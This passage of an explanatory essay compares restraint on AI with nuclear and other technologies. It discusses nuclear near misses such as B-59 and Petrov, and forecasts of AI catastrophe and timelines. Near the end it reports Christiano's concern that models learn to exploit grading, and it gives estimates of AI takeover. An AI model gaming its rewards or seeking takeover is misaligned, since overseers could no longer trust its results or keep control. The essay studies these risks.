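| Advanced AI | Yes, at the frontier | Partly | Partly | No |

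AI's strongest similarity to the technologies that people delayed or gave up is its small number of producers. Only a few companies can afford to build the most advanced systems, and they depend on specialised chips that few factories can make. This could change if the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling, because each year more people could build what only the leading companies could build before.

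The training of a new AI is harder to recognise than a half-built nuclear reactor. A large data centre needs so much power and equipment that nobody could easily hide it, but inspectors would also have to know what the computers inside were doing. AI Impacts points out that a centre training a new AI may look much like one updating a search engine.

Specialised AI could provide some of what people want from general systems. A program that predicts protein shapes can help find drugs without being able to run a company. But if Barnett and colleagues are right, the largest profits will come from AI that replaces workers entirely, and the only substitute for that AI would be human workers.

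Advantage is the factor that makes AI hardest to delay or give up. Maas notes that people have found it easier to abandon technologies that needed a long, uncertain effort with nothing to sell along the way. AI companies can sell each new model. Customers also pay the company directly, whereas the value of earlier vaccines was spread thinly across the public. Restricting sales might still slow development. When countries stopped building many nuclear plants, engineers had fewer chances to learn to build them cheaply, and the plants stayed expensive. AI Impacts is unsure whether this would hold for AI, because a company might keep improving dangerous systems without releasing them.

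AI restraint might also have to work better than any of these precedents did. Stopping half of the planned nuclear power plants prevents about half of the waste. But if a single AI system could cause a global catastrophe, a ban that stopped nine projects out of ten might only postpone it, though the delay could still be valuable. By this standard, restraint on nuclear weapons would be a failure, because nine states have them even though most gave them up or never built them.

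Grace answers the problem of advantage by arguing that an AI system that would probably kill everyone, including its builders, is worth less than nothing to them. They would have no economic reason to build it and would do so only by mistake. If she is right, the uselessness of Teller's bomb, usually raised as an objection, is a reason for hope. But her argument depends on the builders recognising the danger. The mirror-life scientists persuaded one another of the danger in their work, but their field was small and nobody stood to make much money from mirror life. An AI company that puts the chance of disaster at 10% and expects enormous profits otherwise may still think it has a great deal to gain.

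## Nuclear near misses and the influence of individuals

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945, though none of the great powers has given them up. Some researchers credit deterrence and careful procedures, while others think the world has been lucky. Much of the argument concerns a few incidents in which one officer's judgement may have prevented a disaster.

### Vasili Arkhipov and the submarine B-59

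On 1 October 1962, four Soviet diesel submarines left the Arctic for Cuba. According to the National Security Archive (2012), each carried one nuclear torpedo, and the captains had spoken orders to fire it if an attack breached the hull. Three weeks later, President Kennedy announced a naval blockade of Cuba, where the Soviet Union was installing nuclear missiles.

On 27 October, American ships surrounded one of the submarines, B-59, and dropped practice depth charges, small explosives used to signal a submarine to surface. Washington had explained this signal to the Soviet Foreign Ministry, but the submarine commanders said years later that the message never reached them.

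Vadim Orlov, who ran the radio interception team on B-59, describes what followed in the National Security Archive's *Recollections of Vadim Orlov*. The batteries were almost flat, the temperature was at least 45°C, and men were fainting one after another. The explosions went on for about four hours. The captain, Valentin Savitsky, couldn't reach the General Staff and ordered an officer to prepare the nuclear torpedo, shouting that the war might already have started. He then consulted the political officer, Ivan Maslennikov, and Vasili Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, who was travelling on B-59. Savitsky then decided to surface.

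Other accounts suggest that the greater danger came after the submarine had surfaced. That night an American plane flew low over it, blinded the men on the conning tower with searchlights and fired past them. In a 2012 interview summarised by the National Security Archive (2022), Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines, said that Savitsky thought he was under attack and called for an emergency dive and the nuclear torpedo. But a signals officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky couldn't get below quickly. Arkhipov, who was still on the tower, saw that the Americans were signalling rather than attacking, called Savitsky back and calmed him down. Peace News, which draws on Serhii Plokhy's history *Nuclear Folly*, adds that an American destroyer was flashing an apology for the plane's behaviour.

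In both accounts, Arkhipov helped persuade a frightened captain not to act. He also had some formal power. *Too Close for Comfort* (Lewis, Williams and colleagues, 2014), a report for the London think tank Chatham House, says that three senior officers on B-59 had to agree before it could launch a nuclear torpedo. On the other three submarines, only the captain and the political officer had to agree.

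If B-59 had fired its nuclear torpedo, a general war could have followed, but not automatically. The torpedo would have hit warships rather than a city, and Kennedy would have had to decide how to respond. He dreaded that decision. When he learned that his navy had found a Soviet submarine, he asked whether the first clash could be with "almost anything but that". The United States then had about 27,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 3,000, according to the historian Barton Bernstein in *Reconsidering the Perilous Cuban Missile Crisis 50 Years Later*.

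The evidence for this is weaker than the many retellings suggest. Neither Orlov nor Ketov saw what happened on the tower, and Ketov wasn't on B-59. Arkhipov was there, but in a 1997 talk, translated as *Vice Admiral Vasili Arkhipov on Soviet Submarine Operations*, he said nothing about his own role. He said that a captain in Savitsky's position could have instinctively dived and assumed he was at war, but that the searchlights had left Savitsky physically unable to give orders. Arkhipov had a motive to play the story down because he thought a newspaper had published it to discredit the Soviet armed forces. The accounts also conflict about whether the order reached the torpedo crew after the submarine surfaced. Ketov said it didn't, while Peace News describes the crew closing the torpedo tube doors afterwards.

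Several crew members say that Savitsky gave the order, so he probably did, but a captain who orders a weapon prepared doesn't always intend to fire it. Lewis and colleagues report that Nikolai Shumkov, who captained another of the submarines, also had torpedoes readied, mainly because he feared that his political officer would report him for seeming reluctant. Thomas Blanton, the National Security Archive's director, said in 2002 that "a guy named Arkhipov saved the world", but he introduced the remark as a sound bite, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*. A more cautious conclusion is that Arkhipov helped to stop a captain who might have fired a nuclear weapon, though nobody knows how likely the captain was to fire it.

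### Stanislav Petrov and the false alarm

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at Serpukhov-15, the control centre for the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites. The computers indicated that the United States had launched five missiles. Relations between the two countries were very bad because a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner three weeks earlier, killing 269 people.

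Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false. According to Lewis and colleagues, he did so mainly because Soviet planners expected an American first strike to involve far more than five missiles, and because the system couldn't detect the missiles' trails. He then waited 15 to 20 minutes to find out whether he was right. He later suggested that the satellite had mistaken reflected sunlight for launches.

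Petrov decided to insist that a new system, which its designers were proud of, had made a mistake. In some versions of the story, including one from Arms Control Wonk (2019), he saved the world by not notifying his superiors, but he couldn't have kept the alarm secret because the computers sent such alarms up the chain of command automatically.

Akarinohon's encyclopedia article *Stanislav Petrov* describes a disagreement among experts about what would have happened if Petrov had confirmed the alarm. Bruce Blair, an expert on nuclear command, thought that Soviet leaders would have retaliated if they had been told of an attack and had only a couple of minutes to decide. Pavel Podvig, who studies Russia's nuclear forces, points out that at least three more levels of command would have assessed the alarm first. He also argues that Soviet forces planned to absorb an attack before retaliating.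 The General Staff might have responded to an alarm alone by issuing a preliminary command that made a later launch possible, but it would have waited for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before launching anything.

Podvig's argument is more convincing because it is based on how the system worked, while Blair is guessing how frightened leaders would behave. His guess isn't absurd, though, because Soviet intelligence had orders to look for signs of a surprise attack, and historians still disagree about how seriously the leadership expected one.

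The protection provided by the higher levels depends on whether they would have made the same mistake. Suppose, using invented numbers, that Petrov had confirmed the alarm, that each of three headquarters had a 20% chance of believing it, and that the leaders then had a 10% chance of launching. If the headquarters judged independently, the chance of a launch would be 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,250. But they might have relied on the same satellites and on each other. If the first had a 20% chance of believing the alarm and each of the others had an 80% chance once the level below believed it, the chance of a launch would be 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1, or about 1 in 78. Three safeguards that are likely to make the same mistake can therefore provide little more protection than one.

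### Whether luck or control kept the peace

Lewis and colleagues examined 13 incidents between 1962 and 2002 and concluded that the world has been lucky. They found that individuals had prevented nuclear use several times, often by disobeying instructions. In November 1962, for example, a British intelligence officer in Moscow, Gervase Cowell, received a coded telephone call warning of an imminent Soviet attack. He was supposed to tell London, but he guessed correctly that the Soviet authorities had arrested his agent and learned the code, and told nobody.

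Benoît Pelopidas, who co-wrote the Chatham House report, developed the argument in *The unbearable lightness of luck* (2017). He thinks overconfidence in people's ability to control nuclear weapons is itself dangerous, because a government that survives a crisis by luck and credits its own skill may take a bigger risk next time. Many historians of the missile crisis have moved toward his view. *The Cuban Missile Crisis at 60*, a review of their books, notes that recent histories tend to describe the crisis as both a lucky draw and a near-catastrophe, whereas earlier ones described an American victory.

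*"On The Brink"—Really?* (Tertrais 2017) reviews much the same history and concludes that no incident since the Second World War came close to nuclear war. *Long Live the (Nuclear) Revolution* (d'Ambruoso 2021) argues that so many different leaders and states have avoided using nuclear weapons that chance is a poor explanation. D'Ambruoso thinks crises frighten leaders, who then become more cautious, set up hotlines and look for ways to live with each other. In *How Dangerous?* (2020), the historian Francis Gavin doubts that thermonuclear war has been a real threat since 1962.

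The Chatham House list includes different kinds of event, and some support Tertrais. During the 1973 Arab–Israeli war, Israel's defence minister, Moshe Dayan, reportedly asked to prepare a nuclear demonstration, and the prime minister, Golda Meir, refused. Her refusal was an ordinary exercise of authority. In 1979 a training tape made American computers show a Soviet attack, and officers found the mistake by checking radar data, as they should have. Procedure also worked in June 1980, but only just, when a faulty computer chip produced a warning of 2,200 missiles. The national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, was a minute away from telling President Carter when a colleague rang to say that no other system had detected them.

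B-59 is a better example of luck, because no procedure put a signals officer in the captain's way. It also shows a gap in the theory of deterrence, which explains why people who want to live don't start nuclear wars. Savitsky thought the war had probably begun and, in Orlov's account, expected to die whatever he did, so the threat of retaliation gave him no reason to hold back.

On the same day, the pilot of an American U-2 spy plane got lost near the North Pole and strayed into Soviet airspace. The fighters sent to escort him home carried nuclear missiles, and each fighter pilot was physically able to fire them alone. Khrushchev later wrote to Kennedy that his forces could easily have mistaken the U-2 for a nuclear bomber.

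Deterrence probably explains why Kennedy and Khrushchev both looked for a way out, but it can't fully explain the peace, and some versions of the theory themselves rely on luck. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023) discusses Thomas Schelling's idea that a country can put pressure on its rival by letting a crisis become harder to control, so that war might start even though neither side wants it. Weiner (2023) notes that histories of the Cold War often credit this kind of threat with keeping the peace. If those histories are right, the threat worked only because there was a real risk of war, so the peace depended partly on luck.

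### Contingency without control

*Luck in War*, published in the military magazine Armed Forces Journal, treats "luck" and "contingency" as the same thing, but an outcome can depend on what people do without anybody controlling it. Suppose a woman runs a red light and misses a lorry by a second because its driver had stopped to buy a coffee. If he hadn't stopped, they would have collided, so her survival depended on his choice. But he wasn't protecting her, because he didn't know she existed. She could have stopped at the light, but she didn't control where the lorry was.

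If the signals officer on the Soviet submarine B-59 had left the tower a few seconds earlier, Savitsky might have got below and dived. The outcome was therefore contingent on the signals officer's timing, but he had no way of knowing that. The formula for contingency counts only what people could have known at the time, so his timing scores zero. The Soviet navy's decision to put nuclear torpedoes on submarines it couldn't reliably contact scores higher, as does the American decision to drop explosives around them.

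Martin Sherwin (2020) says in *Martin J. Sherwin gives a reinterpretation of the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the crisis ended peacefully partly because Kennedy rejected his military chiefs' recommendation to attack Cuba and partly because of luck. Although governments can't control luck, they can reduce how often they have to depend on it in a crisis.

### How little survival proves

The fact that there has been no nuclear war does not settle the argument. The table shows how likely the world would have been to get through ten independent crises without a nuclear war if each had the same chance of ending in one.

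| Chance of war in each crisis | Chance of getting through all ten | How strongly survival favours a 1% chance over this one |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | – |
| 5% | 60% | 1.5 to 1 |
| 10% | 35% | 2.6 to 1 |
| 20% | 11% | 8.4 to 1 |
| One in three | 1.7% | 52 to 1 |

Someone who began by thinking that a 1% and a 5% chance of nuclear war per crisis were equally likely should now put the probability of the lower figure at about 60%, only slightly above the initial 50%. The difference between the two figures matters because ten more crises would carry a 10% chance of war at the lower figure and a 40% chance at the higher one. The world would have to get through about 73 crises before its survival was 20 times as likely at 1% as at 5%.

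Survival is strong evidence against the most alarming estimates, at least as averages across crises. Kennedy put the chance of war in 1962 at "between one in three and even", though Stigler (2016) questions that figure in *The Danger of False Peril*. If all ten crises had been that dangerous, the world would almost certainly not have avoided war. But Kennedy could still have been right about 1962, since a single crisis with a one-in-three chance of war ends peacefully two times out of three.

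The calculation assumes that all crises are alike, though *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) points out that scholars disagree about what drives them. It also assumes that nobody learns from crises, but the United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline because of the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. Andrew Bennett, a political scientist, notes that governments keep some records secret, so the known crises are probably only part of the total. A higher total could make survival stronger evidence that the risk in each crisis was low. If there were 50 crises, getting through them all would favour a 1% risk per crisis over a 5% risk by about 8 to 1.

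### Whether survivors can trust the record

Bostrom's worry about natural extinction, that only survivors can do the calculation, also applies to nuclear war. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom gave the problem a name in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010). They argued that people will underestimate the frequency of a catastrophe that tends to kill everyone who might record it. If the catastrophe has a probability P of happening and humanity has a probability Q of surviving it, then among the histories that still have people in them, the proportion that contain the catastrophe is

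PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

If P is 50% and Q is 10%, this comes to about 9%. Survivors who estimated the probability of a catastrophe from how often one occurs in such histories would arrive at less than a fifth of the true figure.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas disputes this in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (2024). He accepts that nobody could find an extinction in their own past, but denies that this biases risk estimates the way leaving failed companies out of a survey biases profit estimates. An example shows why he may be right. A woman picks up a revolver that is equally likely to be empty or to have a bullet in one of its six chambers. She plays Russian roulette with it ten times, spinning the cylinder before each pull, and survives. She could not have lived to observe the other result, but she still has good reason to think the gun is empty. With a bullet in it, she would have had only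 a 16% chance of surviving, so her survival favours the empty gun by about 6 to 1.

Philosophers disagree about how to reason from one's own existence, as they do over the doomsday argument, so Thomas hasn't settled the debate. For nuclear crises, it makes little difference who is right. If Thomas is, ten crises that ended peacefully favour a 1% chance of war per crisis over a 5% chance by 1.5 to 1. If the anthropic shadow means we could only have observed a history without nuclear war, they favour neither. The truth is probably near Thomas's figure, because most nuclear wars would leave survivors. Even if a war had halved today's population, and we weight each history by its population, the ratio would only fall to about 1.3 to 1.

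A near miss with nuclear war was not necessarily a near miss with extinction, though such a war could kill most people. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that soot from burning cities could block enough sunlight to starve more than five billion people after a war between the United States and Russia, and more than two billion after one between India and Pakistan. Even under the higher estimate, billions of people would survive. In a 2025 review, the US National Academies found that great uncertainty remains about the climate effects, including how much would burn and how much soot would rise high enough to stay in the atmosphere for years.

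### What happens when a leader dies

The economists Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken measured how much individuals matter by studying countries that lost a leader purely by chance. These losses allow a comparison that is impossible for October 1962, which nobody can rerun with a different officer on B-59.

Jones and Olken's *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005) studied 57 national leaders who had died in office of illness or in accidents since the Second World War. Ordinary changes of leader reveal little about a leader's effect on economic growth, because voters often remove a government when the economy is doing badly. The timing of a heart attack or a plane crash has much less to do with the economy. Jones and Olken compared each country's growth in the years before and after the death, and tested whether the changes in either direction were larger than the usual ups and downs. They didn't expect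 growth to rise or fall on average, since some successors are better and some are worse.

The changes were larger, mostly in autocracies. Jones and Olken estimated that a one-standard-deviation difference in leader quality changes growth by about 1.5 percentage points a year. One standard deviation is roughly the gap between an average leader and one better than five out of six others, and the extra growth would make a country about 16% richer after ten years than it would otherwise have been. They found no clear effect in democracies, where courts, parliaments and parties limit what a leader can do.

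Their later paper, *Hit or Miss?* (2009), compares assassination attempts that succeeded with ones that failed. In one failed attempt, in November 1939, a bomb went off in a Munich beer hall 13 minutes after Adolf Hitler had left early because bad weather had changed his travel plans. Jones and Olken collected 298 attempts on national leaders between 1875 and 2004, of which 59 killed their target. They focused on the 251 in which the attacker's weapon went off, because whether the leader died was then largely a matter of luck.

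A country was about 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt, and the difference was still visible ten years later. The gap may exist partly because autocrats who survive become more repressive. The deaths of democratic leaders made no such difference. The effects on war were less clear, but assassinations seemed to make small conflicts worse and may have helped to end large ones.

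Both studies are good evidence that individuals sometimes matter. But their samples are small, and they are better at showing that leaders differ than at showing which leaders were good. William Easterly and Steven Pennings later found that a country's average growth under a leader is a poor guide to what the leader contributed. The studies also measure growth and political institutions, so applying their findings to dangerous technology takes some guesswork.

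The most useful clue is that leaders mattered more when fewer people could stop them. *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability* (McDermott, 2026) argues that many of the newer nuclear states have such leaders, and that institutions and public opinion do less to check their overconfidence and other biases. But the difference between democracies and autocracies may be smaller for nuclear weapons than for economic policy, because an American president needs Congress to pass a budget but can order a nuclear launch without anyone's approval.

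Nixon could end the American biological weapons programme with an announcement, but the head of one company can't stop its rivals from building a technology. Still, even a small difference between individuals could matter enormously, because the next leader can reverse a bad economic policy but not a nuclear war.

Requiring several people to agree reduces dependence on any individual, but as with the Soviet headquarters, it helps much less if they are likely to make the same mistake. The officers on B-59 had been breathing the same air and hearing the same explosions, and none of them knew whether war had started, so requiring a third officer to agree may have added less protection than it seems.

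## Forecasts and what they assume people will do

Most published forecasts give a single probability of catastrophe, which averages over whatever governments, companies and voters may do. Few people have asked forecasters to compare how the next century would go under two different policies.

People who worry about AI call the probability that it will kill everyone "p(doom)". According to Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, more people began asking what p(doom) was after Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. The following month, Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%.

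Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such figures are not based on data. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, jokes that making up a number is easier than keeping track of all the considerations. They are right that nobody has data on how often AI kills everyone, but even a forecaster with perfect judgement would leave out something important by giving only one figure.

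### How one number hides the choice

Suppose that AI companies will either race or hold back. The overall probability of catastrophe is then

P(catastrophe) = P(race) × P(catastrophe | race) + P(hold back) × P(catastrophe | hold back)

The table applies this to three imaginary forecasters.

| Forecaster | Risk if companies race | Risk if they hold back | Chance that they race | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
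| Amina | 30% | 5% | 80% | 25% |
| Boris | 30% | 5% | 20% | 10% |
| Clara | 10% | 10% | 50% | 10% |

Amina and Boris agree completely about the technology and disagree only about what companies will do. Boris thinks that holding back removes 25 percentage points of risk, while Clara thinks it achieves nothing. A journalist who asked only for the overall figure would miss this and report that Amina is a pessimist and that Boris and Clara agree.

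Real forecasters rarely publish the middle columns. Hubinger's figure, for instance, must include a guess about what his own employer will do, which raises the old question of whether people can predict their own decisions.

### Ord's one in six

Toby Ord's well-known estimate gives humanity a one-in-six chance of an existential catastrophe this century. Unusually, he also said what it assumes people will do. In *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), a podcast interview, he explained that it is "not a business as usual estimate" and allows for a good chance that people will recognise the dangers and respond. If they mostly carry on ignoring the dangers, his best guess is about one in three.

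Ord compared this to Russian roulette. He said humanity is heading for a game with two bullets in the gun, will probably take one out, and could take out both "if we really got our act together". On these figures, the chance of survival is about 67% under business as usual and close to 100% with an excellent response, so contingency, the difference between them, is about 33 percentage points. Ord suggested that one in three should perhaps be the headline figure, because people could remove that much risk.

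The true score could be higher, because governments could do worse than business as usual by starting new arms races or cutting existing precautions. It could also be lower, because removing both bullets would need a degree of cooperation between countries that Ord considers very hard to achieve. If the best feasible course removes only one bullet, contingency falls to about 17 points.

Ord preferred to lead with his one-in-six estimate because business as usual is hard to define. It could mean that safety spending stays at today's level or keeps growing at today's rate. An ordinary probability avoids this problem, but the forecaster then has to account for whether people will follow his advice.

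He expected them to respond partly because near misses would alarm them. Covid-19, which spread around the world just as his book came out, tested this. In his February 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord said that the pandemic had made catastrophe easier to imagine, but that spending on defence against future pandemics was disappointingly weak in Britain and even worse in the United States. Countries had united against the virus for a few months and then returned to their usual quarrels. If we treat his one-in-six estimate of the risk as an even bet between business as usual and an excellent response, cutting the chance of an excellent response to one in four would raise the risk to 25%.

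Ord thought the risk from climate change had fallen. He thought the risk from nuclear weapons had risen because of the war in Ukraine, the likely end of the last arms control treaty between the United States and Russia, and the withdrawal of a foundation that had supplied about 45% of the funding for work on nuclear peace. He saw both good and bad developments on pandemics and AI. Companies were racing to build AI, which worried him, but governments had begun to take the danger seriously much faster than he had expected. He left his estimates unchanged because he had rounded them heavily and none had "moved that far".

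His account of climate change shows two ways a forecast can become more favorable. People have cut emissions below what they would otherwise have been, which reduced the risk. Scientists have also narrowed their estimate of the likely warming if carbon dioxide doubles, from 1.5–4.5°C to 2.5–4°C. The new range makes extreme warming seem less likely, but it does not make the climate itself safer. Both changes lower the estimated risk, but only the first shows that the outcome depends on choices.

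*Critical review of The Precipice* notes that AI accounts for about ten of the seventeen percentage points in Ord's total. He estimated a 50% chance that people build something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that they then lose control of their future. Changing the second figure to 2% and keeping everything else the same would lower the total to about 8%.

Ord warned in his book that any of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. For AI, the range is about 3% to 30%, which is wider than the gap between his business-as-usual figure and his best guess. The ratio between those two figures may still be more reliable than either one. If he overestimated the danger of AI, he probably did so in both, and business as usual could still be twice as risky.

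### The Persuasion Tournament

Ord's estimates were one person's judgements. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies forecasting methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to gather forecasts from a large group. It recruited 89 superforecasters, who had been unusually accurate in earlier forecasting contests, and 80 experts on particular dangers or on existential risk in general. Participants made forecasts alone, discussed them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then joined mixed teams and revised their answers. The tournament took about four months.

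Forecasting organisers cannot wait until 2100 to reward the most accurate participants. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes one substitute, bonuses for people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. The organisers also asked about 2024, 2030 and 2050 so that they could later check whether people who forecast the near future well also forecast the distant future well.

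The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe here means that at least 10% of people die within five years.

| Event by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.1% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.07% | 0.55% |

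The two groups hardly converged, despite months of argument and a financial incentive to persuade. This is discouraging, because people who share evidence and reason well should move closer to agreement. One possible explanation is selection bias in both groups. People who expect disaster are more likely to become experts on it, while superforecasters earned their reputations on questions where it is usually correct to predict no dramatic change.

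The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in 2023 with 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. Participants spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project and learned to summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the gap. They also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds, but one of the best they found would be expected to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point.

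The sceptics and the concerned group were much closer about the next thousand years. Asked about a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, a large fall in population and widespread misery, the sceptics gave a 30% chance and the concerned group 40%. Much of their dispute was therefore about how soon AI would change the world. Sceptics who expect slow change also expect people to have longer to choose how to respond.

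### Forecasts that depend on how fast AI improves

These figures are now several years old. The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and the public. Its ninth round, held in May and June 2026 and reported in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), covered two scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant, while in the rapid one it matches or beats the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

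In September the institute also began publishing forecasts by AI models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) takes the median of four leading models' forecasts. The table compares the models' forecasts with the experts' median forecasts of a catastrophe caused by AI, again defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

| By the end of | Experts, slow progress | Experts, no condition | Experts, rapid progress | AI models, no condition |
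|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% | 0.47% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 6% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 12.3% |

The experts think rapid progress multiplies the risk by about five over the century. In their written explanations, optimists and pessimists agreed that this is because governments and society would have less time to adapt. Some also expected smaller disasters to force protective laws, the kind of response Ord had hoped for, before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

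The experts gave a single forecast for slow AI progress, whatever its cause, so the gap of eight percentage points by 2100 isn't quite the benefit of slowing AI down. Progress might be slow because the remaining technical problems are very hard, in which case AI could stay weak for decades. But if a law held companies back until 2030, they might be able to catch up by 2035.

The median expert and the median superforecaster also forecast one choice directly, giving a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union will restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the American government cut off foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. This didn't count as such a restriction because Anthropic had already released the models.

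### Forecasts with and without a policy

The most direct evidence about the effect of choices comes from asking the same people to estimate a risk with and without a policy. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, a 2025 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, did this with 46 experts on biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters. They estimated the chance that humans would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028.

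The median expert put the baseline risk of such an epidemic at 0.3% a year. If AI language models gained certain abilities, such as matching a leading team of virologists at solving laboratory problems, the estimate rose to 1.5%. If companies also protected their models against misuse and suppliers had to screen orders for synthetic DNA, it fell to about 0.4%. At a constant rate, the risk over ten years would be about 14% without these safeguards and 4% with them. The experts therefore thought policy could remove most of the risk AI added. An epidemic of this size, though, would be far smaller than Covid-19 and far from an existential catastrophe.

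MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a broader survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of harm from AI, had less encouraging results. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of these harms at least a 10% chance of reaching a catastrophic level by 2030. With practical, cost-effective precautions, five stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%. A million deaths, $100 billion of damage or the collapse of democratic norms would each count as catastrophic, so the bar was again much lower than extinction. The experts considered only modest precautions, so the survey doesn't show what a treaty or a long pause could achieve.

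Forecasts of this kind can easily mislead, because governments don't adopt policies at random. Suppose that AI is equally likely to be hard or easy to control, and that a strict law would halve the risk either way, from 30% to 15% if it is hard and from 2% to 1% if it is easy. Alarming accidents are more common if AI is hard to control, so the chance that governments pass the law is 80% if it is hard and 10% if it is easy.

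A forecaster who hears that the law has passed should think AI is probably hard to control and put the risk at about 13%. If she hears that it hasn't passed, she should put the risk at about 7%. Both forecasts are correct, but someone who compared them would wrongly conclude that the law nearly doubles the danger. Similarly, people who travel by ambulance are more likely to die that day than people who take the bus. To measure what a policy does, researchers have to ask what would happen if governments adopted it for reasons unrelated to the danger, such as a close election.

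When a conditional forecast predicts what will happen with and without a law, only one of the two predictions can be tested. If governments pass the law, nobody finds out what would have happened without it. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, and lists conditional questions first among the remaining challenges. The Forecasting Research Institute has also started collecting AI models' forecasts of what would happen under different policies, but describes these forecasts as preliminary.

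### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its dates for advanced AI much closer. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

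The forecast for 2027 assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", so it predicts what will happen if people don't choose to slow down. The forecasters call for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, because they think companies are not on track to instill the intended goals in the kind of system the forecast describes.

Lifland and colleagues rely mainly on an estimate by METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems. METR estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly thanks to AI, though it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given that less than a 4% chance. They were right to revise a model that did so badly, but its failure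 is also a reason not to rely heavily on the new dates. Simpler methods that extend recent trends give dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues have moved their dates both later and earlier. Their scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), has one ending in which developers slow down and another in which they race. When they published it, they thought 2027 was the most likely year, though their median dates were later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the three months or so to April.

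Other experts expect AI to advance much more slowly. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median LEAP expert expected AGI by 2050. Part of the gap comes from definitions, because LEAP's question is when more than half its panel will agree that AGI exists, and the panel may take years to agree about a system already in use. But definitions are unlikely to explain the whole gap, which is more than twenty years.

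Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI on human feedback, told a Hinton Lectures audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for getting high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to exploit the grading.

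Christiano's remark deserves attention because he knows the technology well and has spent years trying to make it safe. But "high" could mean 10% or 60%, which is why Ord thought it would be almost irresponsible to call a risk serious without giving a number. In a 2023 post, *My views on “doom”*, Christiano gave estimates that depend heavily on how "doom" is defined. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, the chance that most people die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI at 20%, and the chance that humanity irreversibly spoils its future within those ten years at 46%.

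### Checking a forecast of catastrophe

Anyone can check a weather forecaster's 10% chances of rain by counting how often it rained after hundreds of such forecasts. Nobody can do this for extinction, and if a forecast AI catastrophe happens, there may be nobody left to check the forecast. Survival is weak evidence, as it is with nuclear crises. A decade without an AI catastrophe would favour a 1% forecast for that decade over a 10% forecast by only 1.1 to 1, and over a 50% forecast by only about 2 to 1.

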